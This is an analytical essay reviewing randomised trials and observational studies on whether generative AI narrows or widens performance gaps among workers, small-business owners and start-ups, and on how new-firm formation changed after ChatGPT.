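Support agents hired by one firm for the same job have much in common. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues tested a much wider range of people in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 and compared those who had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree or diploma with those who had completed less or none. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

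Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised the more educated group's scores by 0.834 standard deviations and the less educated group's by 1.242, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139.

Much of this improvement came from the model. Of the participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its entire text into their reply, and the less educated did so more often. Because an employer would learn little about the writers from the finished emails, Cruces and colleagues asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem again immediately afterwards, without AI. Among the less educated, those who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they still did worse than the more educated participants who had used it, by 0.200.

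Among participants who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer on the task wrote emails of the same quality as those who spent less time, but scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on later questions testing what they had retained. The researchers did not assign people to work longer, so this difference may partly reflect who chose to.

About a third of the people who started the experiment did not finish, at similar rates with and without AI. The task was also self-contained and required no knowledge of the business or its customers. In real jobs, workers with more schooling or experience often have that knowledge.

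### Skill in using the model

The Argentine participants had a well-defined question and an assistant that already held the relevant facts. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) set a more open task. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves how large language models work, for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group then scored 56% on a test, and the others scored 48%.

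Anand and Idan found that AI interaction competence, the ability to ask precise questions, check the answers and refine them, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. University grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Beginners with this skill gained more than advanced students, while beginners without it gained much less.

A list of the main topics in a sensible order seemed to help the second kind of beginner. Beginners who received the list along with ChatGPT scored 45% on average, against 38% for those with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The list helped students with little skill in using AI the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The groups were small, and the effect of the list could be due to chance.

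The evidence that skill with AI matters more than grades is promising but limited. The paper lists this skill among the things students rated themselves on, but elsewhere says it was inferred from their behaviour, so it is unclear what the measure captures. The students were learning about language models, which may be easier for those who are good at using them. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine from the group with it, which also makes the average gain less certain.

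### When the weaker gain and when the stronger do

Across the studies that Cruces and colleagues review, weaker workers usually gain more from AI. In one experiment with management consultants, AI raised the quality of work by about 43% among lower performers and 17% among higher performers. But among more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mostly to the experienced, and among small business owners in Kenya, the stronger gained while the weaker lost.

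*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) presents a model in which AI can either narrow or widen the gap between workers. A job consists of several tasks, and a worker hands a task to the AI whenever the AI would do it better. Whether the gap narrows depends on how good the AI is compared with the workers, and on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the others.

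An invented example with two pairs of support agents shows how this works. Each agent has one skill score for finding the answer and another for handling the customer, and her output is the sum of the two. The AI can only find answers. In the first pair, one agent scores 8 for finding answers and 7 for handling customers, while the other scores 2 and 4, so the first agent is better at both tasks. In the second pair, one agent scores 8 and 4 and the other scores 2 and 7, so each is better at one task.

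| AI's skill at finding answers | Gap when one agent is better at both | Gap when each is better at one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 3, with the other agent now ahead |

A weak AI narrows the gap in both pairs. As the AI improves, the gap in the first pair shrinks until only the difference in handling customers remains. In the second pair, the gap closes and then reopens in the other agent's favor, because the AI has made the first agent's main strength worthless. Benzell and Myers find that the gap falls and later rises in many of the cases they study. A trial with a 2020 model may therefore be a poor guide to how a 2026 model affects the same workers.

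The studies also differ in whether users had to come up with their own questions. The support tool offered suggestions unprompted, and the Argentine assistant already had the report, so people needed little skill to get something useful. The Texan students had to decide what to ask, as do teachers with a chatbot and most owners of small firms. People in this position need to ask good questions and check the answers, and those who can't may gain little however good the model is.

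Narrowing the gaps in workers' performance may not narrow the gaps in their pay. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, objects that experiments like these leave out several ways in which AI could affect inequality. For instance, they hold the job and the people in it fixed, but a firm whose beginners perform like veterans might hire more beginners, pay veterans less or replace both. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* models the whole labour market and allows people to change occupations. In its simulations, AI narrows wage inequality whether progress is slow or rapid, mainly because it lowers the skill that tasks require. The support agents' wage records could have provided a first test of this result, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not receive them.

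## Business owners given an AI adviser or examples of AI use

The owner of a small business must decide which problem to work on, unlike a customer support agent, who deals with whatever problem the next customer brings. She may also wait months to find out whether she chose well. Two randomised trials tested whether AI helps with this kind of work. In Kenya, owners given an AI adviser did no better on average than owners given business guides. In a programme for start-ups where every firm had AI tools, those that also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI reported almost twice the revenue of the rest.

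### An adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from May to November 2023 with 640 Kenyan business owners, recruited through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Many sold food, clothes or farm produce, and others ran internet cafés. Most made a profit of $15 to $340 a month.

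The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get the adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and appeared in WhatsApp as an ordinary contact. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with little money, avoid costly ideas, and answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a number to hear more about a suggestion. In a five-minute introduction, they learned that the advice might be wrong and were urged to describe their business in detail.

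The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that owners seldom read such guides, and only one of the 640 mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business. Anyone could already download the guides, so the trial in effect compared a chatbot with documents on the web. Owners used the adviser far more. More than 85% of those who had it asked it something, the median user sent eight or nine messages, and the average user received about two dozen suggestions.

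To measure the effect, Otis and colleagues asked owners for their sales and profits over the past week and the past month, three times before the adviser was introduced and four times in the two months afterwards. They combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations. They also compared owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial with those whose businesses had performed below it. Almost all owners (97%) completed every survey, so dropout is not a serious concern.

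| Owners | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | Range of uncertainty | Approximate change in sales or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detectable |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Stronger half before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

These figures come from the working paper. The version that the journal *Management Science* accepted, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the gap at "over 0.20" and the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10%. It says only that stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

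The range for all owners includes a small average gain but excludes one of about 0.4 standard deviations, the gain found in the most favourable trials of AI on writing and office tasks. The pattern is also the reverse of that among customer support agents, where the weakest gained most.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found no evidence for the obvious explanation, that stronger owners asked better questions. The stronger and weaker halves sent similar numbers of messages of similar length, and about a fifth of each half's questions were about new business ideas. The researchers also trained a statistical model on the text of some owners' questions and used it to predict whether the remaining owners came from the stronger or the weaker half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The same test on the adviser's answers gave 48%. The margin of error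 was about eight points either way, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but not a large one.

The researchers concluded that the owners differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. When surveyed about changes to their business, 41% of owners in the weaker half without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. In the stronger half, the adviser did not raise it. Those owners were instead more likely to describe changes in unusual, specific words, such as "headphones" or "peanut", and about 10 percentage points more likely to say, unprompted, that the AI had helped.

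Some of the changes were inventive. One owner used solar power during blackouts and opened a small salon beside the business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

Otis and colleagues print two full conversations in the appendix to the published paper, one of them with a milk seller from the weaker half. The seller was losing customers after passing on a supplier's price rise. The adviser's suggestions included explaining the rise to customers, selling smaller quantities, and running offers such as "buy one get one free", which would have cut the seller's income per litre when each litre already cost more to buy. The seller then asked what else to sell, and the adviser listed tea,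 cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products. The seller picked dairy products but could not find a reliable supplier. When the seller later reported that yoghurt had not worked, the adviser's next suggestions included making cheese.

The other conversation is with an owner from the stronger half, who runs a fast-food place beside a minibus station. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, but the owner objected that they would cost more than low-income customers could pay. The adviser then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The owner later reported fair returns from one special meal and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The adviser recommended adding dishes one at a time. When it suggested asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers who would not be back.

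The fast-food owner was clearly better at testing the advice against what they knew of their own customers. But the researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, and the owners asked questions of different quality as well as acting differently afterwards. Across all the owners, Otis and colleagues found no such difference in the questions.

Another weakness of this explanation is that owners in the stronger half who lacked the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often (about 55%) than weaker owners who had it (about 53%). Price cuts and advertising therefore cannot be harmful in themselves. They may hurt a business that already makes little profit on each sale, or one that copies the idea without working out the cost, but counting words cannot show which.

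In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. Later versions replaced this explanation with the one based on choice and judgement. The evidence that the adviser affected stronger and weaker owners differently is firmer than the evidence on why.

### How reliable the split is

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find, by chance, one group that gained and another that lost. Otis and colleagues reduced this risk by announcing, before they analysed the results, that they would split owners by earlier performance. They also planned splits by sex and earlier use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a difference. After they adjusted for the three tests, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the performance groups only about 3% of the time.

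The 8% loss among weaker owners is better supported than the 15% gain among stronger owners. The estimate of the loss is fairly precise, but the gain could be zero, because a few very profitable businesses make the average for the stronger group unstable. Summaries of the trial tend to give the two results equal weight.

The result also depends on how one measures success. The researchers had planned four versions of their index, two in shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which measures roughly proportional changes. The second kind gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues reasonably object that this scale gives too much weight to businesses with sales or profits near zero. But in shillings, the same percentage gain looks bigger in a bigger business. That could inflate the gap between stronger and weaker owners, but it could not turn a gain into a loss for the weaker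 ones.

The owners reported all the sales and profit figures themselves. Some stronger owners may have reported better results out of politeness to the researchers who gave them a free tool, since stronger owners were also the most likely to thank the tool. But politeness cannot explain why weaker owners with the same tool reported worse results.

Some owners in the comparison group also used AI. According to the appendix, 36% of all the owners, and 38% of the comparison group, already used ChatGPT at least once a week. According to the researchers' magazine article, however, 80% had never used any generative AI. The two figures cannot both be right. If the appendix is correct, the trial measured what a tailored adviser added for a group in which many people already used a general one, which would make any average gain harder to detect.

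Otis and colleagues surveyed owners about 16 standard practices, such as recording every sale and checking competitors' prices, and found no clear sign that the adviser changed how they ran their businesses day to day. Owners with the adviser also did not clearly report that good advice had become easier to get. The trial ended two months after owners got the adviser, too soon to show whether weaker owners learned from their mistakes.

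### Compared with human advisers

Human advice also has mixed results. VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs Issue 4* (2025), a review of research on poor countries, concludes that mentoring very small firms does not seem to add anything to cheaper classroom training. Mentoring may work better for more advanced firms that want to innovate, although the evidence is limited. The Kenyan result follows a similar pattern, which suggests that part of the difficulty is giving struggling businesses useful advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

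Otis and colleagues put the cost of the AI adviser at a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds of dollars for most training programmes. The estimated gain for stronger owners is similar to the 10% to 15% that good human programmes achieve. Even at that price, the adviser is not worth using for owners whose profits it reduces.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that adding human coaches can help owners use AI advice well, and that the adviser was "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting nearly everyone. The trial tested none of these changes. A better model might also help, since GPT-4 in 2023 had no information about a business beyond what its owner typed. A current model that could read the milk seller's accounts might have detected that there was no room for a discount.

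### Start-ups that saw how others used AI

Office workers who use AI often finish particular tasks faster, yet their firms may hardly change. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, another of the Kenyan trial's researchers, suggest that this is because managers do not know where in the firm AI would be most useful. They define this "mapping problem" as "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process".

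A firm's gains from AI depend partly on which tasks it uses AI for. Suppose the office work behind each job at a repair firm takes four hours, with an hour each for assigning a repairer, scheduling the visit, keeping the books and collecting payment. If AI halves the bookkeeping time, each job takes three and a half hours, and the same office staff can handle 14% more jobs. If it halves the time for all four steps, each job takes two hours, and they can handle twice as many. An owner who thinks of AI as a bookkeeping tool will make only the first change.

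In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen describes a test of the idea on 515 start-ups from around the world. The firms were taking part in a three-month online accelerator, a programme that helps young companies grow quickly. Every firm got free credits to run AI models, access to leading models, and technical training. A randomly chosen half also attended workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work, teams and business models around AI, while the other half attended workshops on general business topics. Since both halves had the same tools, any difference between them should come from what the workshops taught.

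One of the case studies concerned a firm that tests software for clients. Such a firm normally needs more staff for each new client, but this one used AI to build reusable testing tools, so each new client took less work than the one before. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes what some firms in the trial did. A field-services company turned its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection into a chain of AI programs. Another company automated document sorting, rule checking and bid pricing without hiring any technical staff.

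Firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, while the number of people they wanted to hire did not change.

*AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the paper, reports that each extra use of AI led to an estimated 0.85 more completed tasks and 26% more revenue. The figures are consistent, since three extra uses at a compounded 26% each would double revenue. But the estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. They may also have given founders better business ideas, more ambition or useful contacts, in which case the true return on an extra use is lower.

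### What lies behind the 1.9

The revenue figure is striking but calls for caution, because neither the paper's abstract nor the Harvard institute's article gives a range of uncertainty for it, and revenue varies enormously among young companies. *The Mapping Problem*, a blogger's notes on the full paper, mentions a chart in which just under half the firms in each group had any revenue. When so many firms earn nothing, a few large contracts can change the average a lot. The company that automated its bids went from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks with only four customers.

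Suppose each group had 100 firms, and 50 firms in each group earned $2,000 each, for a total of $100,000 per group. If two more firms in one group then earned $45,000 each, that group's total would rise to $190,000, or 1.9 times the other's, though its other 98 firms earned no more than before.

The actual results were probably less lopsided. According to the abstract, revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which is roughly the top 26 of about 257 firms, so the difference extends beyond two or three lucky companies. Even so, most of the extra revenue went to perhaps a tenth of the firms, and the typical start-up gained much less than one would expect from the 1.9 figure.

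The blogger, who wrote the notes with help from AI models, reports that firms did not gain more if they started with more customers or revenue, or if their founders had a technical background. The workshops' effect on winning a paying customer was larger among firms that did not yet have one. If the notes are accurate, the start-up trial differs in this respect from the Kenyan one, where an owner's earlier success determined whether the adviser helped or harmed.

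Most of the data come from weekly reports in which founders described their own progress. Two people independently checked each reported use of AI and removed repeats, and a third settled disagreements. These checks reduce padding, but founders who had just sat through case studies may still have become better at noticing and listing uses of AI that they would have had anyway. At least one listed use, drafting answers for an accelerator application, had little to do with how a firm makes or sells anything. The 44% rise is therefore the least solid of the main results, though the researchers' explanation depends on it. Revenue is harder to inflate by describing the same activities differently.

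The researchers did not measure the quality of the work. One firm replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another had an AI agent draft plans for clinical trials. A serious mistake in such a plan might far outweigh the time saved, and it could take more than three months to discover.

The blogger's notes put the fall in demand for capital at about $220,000 per firm, based on what founders said they needed. Producing more with less capital and the same staff suggests a rise in total factor productivity. But the firms got free AI credits, so their costs left out some of what other companies would have to pay. Some of the new customers may also have come from competitors.

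### What the two trials show together

| | Kenyan owners | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 640 small businesses | 515 high-growth start-ups |
| What one half got | A GPT-4 adviser | Case studies of firms reorganised around AI |
| What the other half got | Business guides | Workshops on general business topics |
| AI tools from the researchers | One half only | Both halves |
| Average result | No detectable change | Revenue 1.9 times as high |
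| Who gained most | Owners already doing well | The top tenth or so of firms by the end |
| Source of the figures | Owners' surveys | Mostly founders' weekly reports |

The two trials suggest that access to AI does nothing on average and that the benefit comes from knowing where to use it, but neither tests the whole claim. Every start-up had AI, so the 1.9 figure does not measure what AI does for a firm that had none. No Kenyan owner saw case studies, so we don't know whether they would have helped. The start-ups also had newer models and founders whom an accelerator had accepted, and they could grow quickly by selling online, whereas a milk seller has a limited number of neighbours to sell to.

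The two groups may also have had different needs. The start-up founders needed ideas about where AI could fit, and the case studies supplied them. The Kenyan owners already had about two dozen ideas each and needed a way to pick the good ones. More examples might only have given them more to choose from. Help with working out the cost of a discount or testing a new product on a small scale might have been more useful. The adviser recommended small trials to both the milk seller and the fast-food owner, but one recommendation in a list of five is easy to overlook.

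Access to knowledge was therefore not enough in either trial. The start-up trial offers some hope, because a few workshops seem to have taught founders where AI could help, and workshops cost little to repeat.

### Other trials with small firms

*AI for social good*, Marsheck's overview for J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that profits grew at small and medium-sized Czech firms, relative to similar firms, after their workers were trained to use AI for marketing, operations and finance. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, the trial's public registration, describes a series of workshops called AI Klub, which also aimed to build networks between firms. This supports the start-up result in more ordinary companies, though the trial took place in a fairly rich country and cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the contacts between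 firms.

Marsheck also describes new sellers on a Chinese shopping site. An AI system chose training materials for each seller based on their performance data, and these sellers earned more than others who got no training. The approach may have worked because sellers did not have to know what to ask. But the comparison does not show whether materials chosen by a person, or the same materials for everyone, would have worked as well.

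Evidence from poor countries is still thin. The charity GiveDirectly gave 832 people in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-powered chatbot along with cash transfers of about $1,000. GiveDirectly writes in *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* that it expected requests for basic business advice and got some, but people soon asked about other matters, such as family conflicts. The messages show that very poor people will use a chatbot when they have one, but not whether their businesses did better.

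*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026) describes a registered trial in Kampala of a customised language model that helps business owners understand their customers and find more of them. The tool focuses on this one problem, whereas the Kenyan adviser answered any question an owner asked, which seems to have been one of its weaknesses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is running a trial with small firms that want to improve their use of AI, to test whether AI tools or help with putting them into practice helps the firms more.

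A trial in Tanzania could be the most informative about access. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) recruited 3,000 business owners and would-be owners for *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*. One quarter can call a free number and ask an AI assistant called AVA questions in Kiswahili. Another quarter get recorded lessons on credit and mobile payments, another get both, and the rest get neither. Callers do not need to read, own a smartphone or pay for data, so the service could reach people who cannot use the web or a WhatsApp chatbot.

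The trial can compare open-ended answers with fixed lessons, which the Kenyan trial could not do because hardly anyone read the guides. However, people who were supposed to get both services had much less access to AVA than planned because of where it appeared in the phone menu. With a target of about 300 final interviews in each group, the researchers also expect to detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. Effects as small as those in Kenya, a loss of 0.09 among weaker owners and a gain of 0.19 among stronger ones, would probably go undetected.

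## New firms after the release of ChatGPT

The Kenyan and start-up trials studied people who already had a business. If generative AI widens access to knowledge as its supporters hope, more people should also start one, because a founder who cannot afford a lawyer, a programmer and a marketing agency can ask a language model to do some of their work. But large companies have the data, computing power and specialists to use AI well, and could use them to keep newcomers out. Economists who have studied business registers and start-up databases generally find that the number of new firms rose in the industries and places best able to use AI, and that these firms are small. There is much less evidence on how many will hire anyone or last.

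### How the comparison works

ChatGPT reached the whole United States at once, so researchers rely on AI exposure, a score for how much of the work in an occupation or industry generative AI could do or is used for. They use the difference-in-differences method of the African cable studies, comparing how the number of new firms changed after November 2022 in more and less exposed industries.

Suppose software consultancy and landscaping each gain 100 new firms a year before ChatGPT. Afterwards, software consultancy gains 130 a year and landscaping gains 108. The estimated effect is 130 ÷ 108 = 1.20, or 20% more new firms in software consultancy, the exposed industry.

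This does not mean that the country has 20% more new firms. If nine people who would have opened landscaping firms open software consultancies instead, landscaping gains 91 new firms and software consulting gains 109. The estimate is again 20%, although the total has not changed. The method can also miss a real effect. If AI helped landscapers as much as consultants, the estimate would be zero.

### More start-ups with fewer staff

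Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured exposure by what people actually use AI for. Anthropic publishes an index of the work tasks that users bring to its Claude chatbot. The economists turned these task scores into scores for occupations, and then for industries:

industry exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the industry's jobs × occupation's score)

More than half of the industries scored about zero, so the "more exposed" group consists mostly of industries with any measured use. AI could perform over 10% of tasks in the most exposed industries, mainly software and other computer services.

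Bena and colleagues' main result uses Data Axle, a commercial directory of American businesses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in the exposed industries than in the others. They also compared the Census Bureau's counts of business applications, which are requests for the tax number that a new business needs, and found a difference of only 3.8%, or 5.5% for applications from corporations. The Census data divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, which mix exposed and unexposed industries and so blur the effect. The directory is more detailed, but it may record some kinds of new business more reliably than others. The true effect could be well below 20%.

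The extra firms were small. Start-ups in exposed categories on Crunchbase, a database that investors use, had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, or about one fewer than the average of 4.6. Their staff also covered fewer occupations. Software developers rose from 6.6% to 11.3% of start-up staff, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and operations managers fell.

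Firm creation also spread to more places. Start-ups usually cluster near venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and near workers who know the industry. After 2022, the number of new firms in exposed industries grew more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main venture capital centres, and in counties with few workers in the industry. This is some of the best evidence that AI can stand in for expertise that is scarce locally.

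Employment in firms no more than a year old rose by 7.4% in exposed industries relative to other industries, and average earnings in those firms rose by about 5%. Employment in older firms did not change significantly. Bena and colleagues conclude that the growing number of start-ups more than makes up for their smaller size. However, 20% more firms that are each 25% smaller would employ 10% fewer people, not 7.4% more. The three figures come from different data sets, and the typical new business probably shrank less than the ambitious start-ups on Crunchbase did.

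Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had 11 employees on average. They scored each start-up's exposure to AI from the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT's release. A start-up whose tasks were all exposed would have cut its staff by about 8% by 2025, relative to one with no exposure. Few if any start-ups are fully exposed, and the average score was 31%, which implies a cut of 2–3%, or roughly a quarter of one job at a start-up of average size.

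Start-ups made these cuts mostly by parting with junior staff and people in hands-on roles, while hiring at about the same rate as before. The cuts were larger, at about 19% for full exposure, in start-ups where a founder had a computer science degree. Many of those who left took lower-paid jobs, and some spent around six months out of work.

New start-ups made up for the lost jobs. Gupta and colleagues divided the country into 8,665 markets, each an industry in one state. In the more exposed markets, the number of start-ups founded each quarter rose by 6% and employment in new start-ups rose by about 5%. Total start-up employment fell by 0.5%, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

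The two studies' findings are more consistent than their summaries suggest. Both found more new firms, smaller teams and more jobs in the newest firms. Gupta and colleagues compared those jobs with cuts at start-ups a few years older, while Bena and colleagues compared them with employment at all older firms, where cuts at the slightly older start-ups would hardly show. Together, the results suggest that AI moved jobs from slightly older start-ups to new ones, but provide little evidence of a net gain.

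### Firms that sell AI and firms that use it

A rise in start-ups after ChatGPT could have two causes. Cheaper access to knowledge might let someone open a travel agency or design studio that would previously have cost too much to start. Generative AI might also make new products possible, as the web did for the first online shops. Bena and colleagues call firms of the first kind AI-enabled, because they use AI in their own operations, and firms of the second kind AI-native, because their product depends on generative AI. A firm can be both.

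Economists used AI tools to search start-ups' websites, job advertisements and interviews. Of the start-ups with enough information to classify, 15.6% were AI-native. Among those founded in 2023 or later, the figure was 42.8%. The share of AI-enabled firms also rose, but less steeply. The economists acknowledge that this comparison is biased, because companies advertise what they sell but have little reason to publish which software they use internally.

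The boom therefore consists partly of new firms building AI products. These firms could still raise productivity by selling their products to other firms, but their growth is not evidence that ordinary people find it easier to start ordinary businesses. The founders were also unrepresentative of the public. After 2022, founders in exposed categories increasingly came from occupations that already used AI heavily, and more of them said they had AI skills. On average they had slightly less formal education and were less likely to have been managers. The share of men did not change.

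AI-native firms also depend heavily on a few suppliers. Only 1.3% of them build underlying models, data or computing infrastructure. About 44% rely heavily on other companies' models for their main product, and another 51% combine such models with substantial work of their own. Most could lose their business if a supplier raised prices or began selling the same product itself. Online shops in 2000 also depended on other companies for their connection, but no single company controlled the web.

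### Small firms in China and solo founders online

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024 onto a grid of cells of about five square kilometres each. They counted a cell as having AI skills if anybody there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They compared these cells with others in the same city in the same quarter, so that city-wide subsidies or lockdowns would not distort the result.

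After ChatGPT's release, cells with AI skills gained about five more new firms a quarter than other cells. In total, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China. Small firms, with registered capital under one million yuan, account for the whole increase, while the number of new larger firms fell. New firms had fewer shareholders, and a smaller share of founders had started another firm in the previous three years, which suggests that AI especially helped first-time founders. The increase was concentrated in retail, business services and online platforms.

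Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using patents unrelated to AI, and the effect largely vanished. When they randomly shuffled the "AI skills" label among cells 100 times, the estimated effects centred on zero. Excluding Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong made little difference to the original result.

The link between ChatGPT and new firms is less direct in China than in the United States, because OpenAI did not offer the chatbot in China. Its release drew attention to the technology and prompted Chinese companies to produce rival models, so an early rise in new firms may reflect excitement and investment more than people using a chatbot to plan a business. The national total would also be too high if some of the extra founders would otherwise have registered firms in nearby neighbourhoods. The gains went to neighbourhoods that already had AI expertise, so if AI helped inexperienced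 founders, it helped those who lived near experts.

Registration counts are a poor measure of a new firm's quality. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote for the ones they like. Launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and by 2025 had nearly doubled from the 2022 level. By 2025 the number of products from a single maker had grown nearly 90% more than the number from teams, and the shift was largest in fields where teams had been the norm, such as financial software.

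Much of the growth came from products that their makers did not update in the following year. Solo makers also tried more unusual combinations of features, which suggests they were experimenting. But teams' share of the highest-ranked products rose after ChatGPT's release. AI seems to have made it easier for one person to launch a product, but not to produce one of the best.

Product Hunt covers only digital products, and many launches never become firms. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a team of five can ask more friends to vote than one person can. That could explain why teams rank higher at any given time, but not obviously why their lead grew.

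### What exposure predicts for each industry

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, used a simpler method that a reader can check by hand. For 19 broad American sectors, he compared the percentage change in monthly business applications between October 2022 and March 2026 with an exposure score that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT. The scores run from −2.00 for farming to 2.04 for finance. The line that best fits the 19 points is:

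growth in applications (%) = 13.2 + 15.0 × exposure

Professional services, which include law, accounting, consulting and software design, score 1.71. The line predicts growth of 13.2 + 15.0 × 1.71, or about 39%, and applications grew by 46%. Construction scores −1.10, so the line predicts a fall of about 3%, but applications rose by 7%.

| Sector | Exposure | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
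| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 44% | 7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | 39% | 46% |
| Management of companies | 1.70 | 39% | 95% |
| Retail | −0.05 | 12% | 10% |
| Construction | −1.10 | −3% | 7% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −2.00 | −17% | −17% |

Exposure to generative AI accounts for about 41% of the variation between sectors in the growth of business applications. The sectors whose growth it predicts least well are among the most exposed. Finance has the highest exposure score, yet its applications grew more slowly than those in retail. Starting a bank or an insurer takes capital and a licence, which a chatbot cannot supply. Applications in management of companies nearly doubled, but from only 3,200 a month. Professional services matter far more, because they supplied about 40% of the net increase across all sectors.

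Gallacher estimated the link between exposure to AI and business applications month by month. A weak link appeared in early 2023, faded, then returned in spring 2024 and kept growing. Averaged over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the link was not statistically significant. He suggests that founders first experimented, then returned as the tools improved, especially once AI agents arrived. The pattern fits that account, but he offers no direct evidence of what the founders used.

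When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 narrower industries, exposure had no clear link to growth unless he gave the larger industries more weight. A comparison between states also found nothing significant. The result therefore depends mainly on a few large sectors.

### Other explanations

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because the jobs that a language model can help with are mostly done on a computer and so can be done from home. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, the correlation between AI exposure and the share of jobs suited to home working is 0.91, and with so few sectors the data cannot separate the two. When he included both measures in an analysis of 82 narrower industries, the AI coefficient changed from 15.8 to −7.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained large.

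He replies that suitability for remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of the effect he wants to measure. That is a fair objection to reading the −7.4 literally, but it also means the comparison cannot show whether AI or remote work brought in more founders. The timing favours AI, since the gap widened in 2024 and after, several years after the move to home working.

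A change in tax rules may also have raised applications without any new businesses being started. In 2021 Congress told payment companies and online marketplaces to report sellers who received more than $600 a year, instead of those with more than $20,000 and 200 sales. This may have led some online sellers to apply for a business tax number. The tax service repeatedly delayed the change, and Congress restored the old limits in July 2025. The change would mostly have affected retail, where applications grew by only 10% in Gallacher's period, less than in the economy as a whole. It also cannot easily explain why applications kept climbing after the old limits returned. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Application Accepted*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that weekly applications rose from about 80,000 in early 2025 to nearly 130,000 in December.

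The same note shows that retail applications ran at about 77,000 a month in early 2026, compared with an average of 34,000 in the 2010s, and that applications in transport and construction had also roughly doubled. AI cannot be the main reason for the growth in sectors where so little of the work suits it. Americans filed about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, so most of the increase came during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The 2025 total of 5.6 million was 11% higher than in 2022.

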